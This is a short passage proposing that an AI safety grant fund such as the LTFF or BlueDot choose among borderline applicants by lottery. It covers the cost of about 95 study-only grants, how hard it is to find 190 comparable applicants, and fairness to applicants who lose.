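A small AI safety fund could accept the applications it is sure about, reject the clearly weak ones, and choose among the rest by lottery. Managers would give up some judgement, but they can barely separate these applications, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Everyone in the lottery would be comparable, so the analysis wouldn't need a narrow band or a correction for scores, and nobody could raise a favourite's score to get them funded. At the LTFF's median of $12,600 for study-only grants, 95 winners would cost about $1.2 million, which the fund would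 have spent on similar applicants anyway.

The difficulty is finding 190 borderline applicants. BlueDot has made 84 career transition grants in total, so finding that many alone would take it a long time. It now reviews Coefficient Giving's applications jointly with that funder, so the two could run a single lottery. This would also keep applicants who lose from getting the money from the other funder. That makes the study cleaner but is hard on those applicants, so the funders should probably let them apply again once the study is finished.
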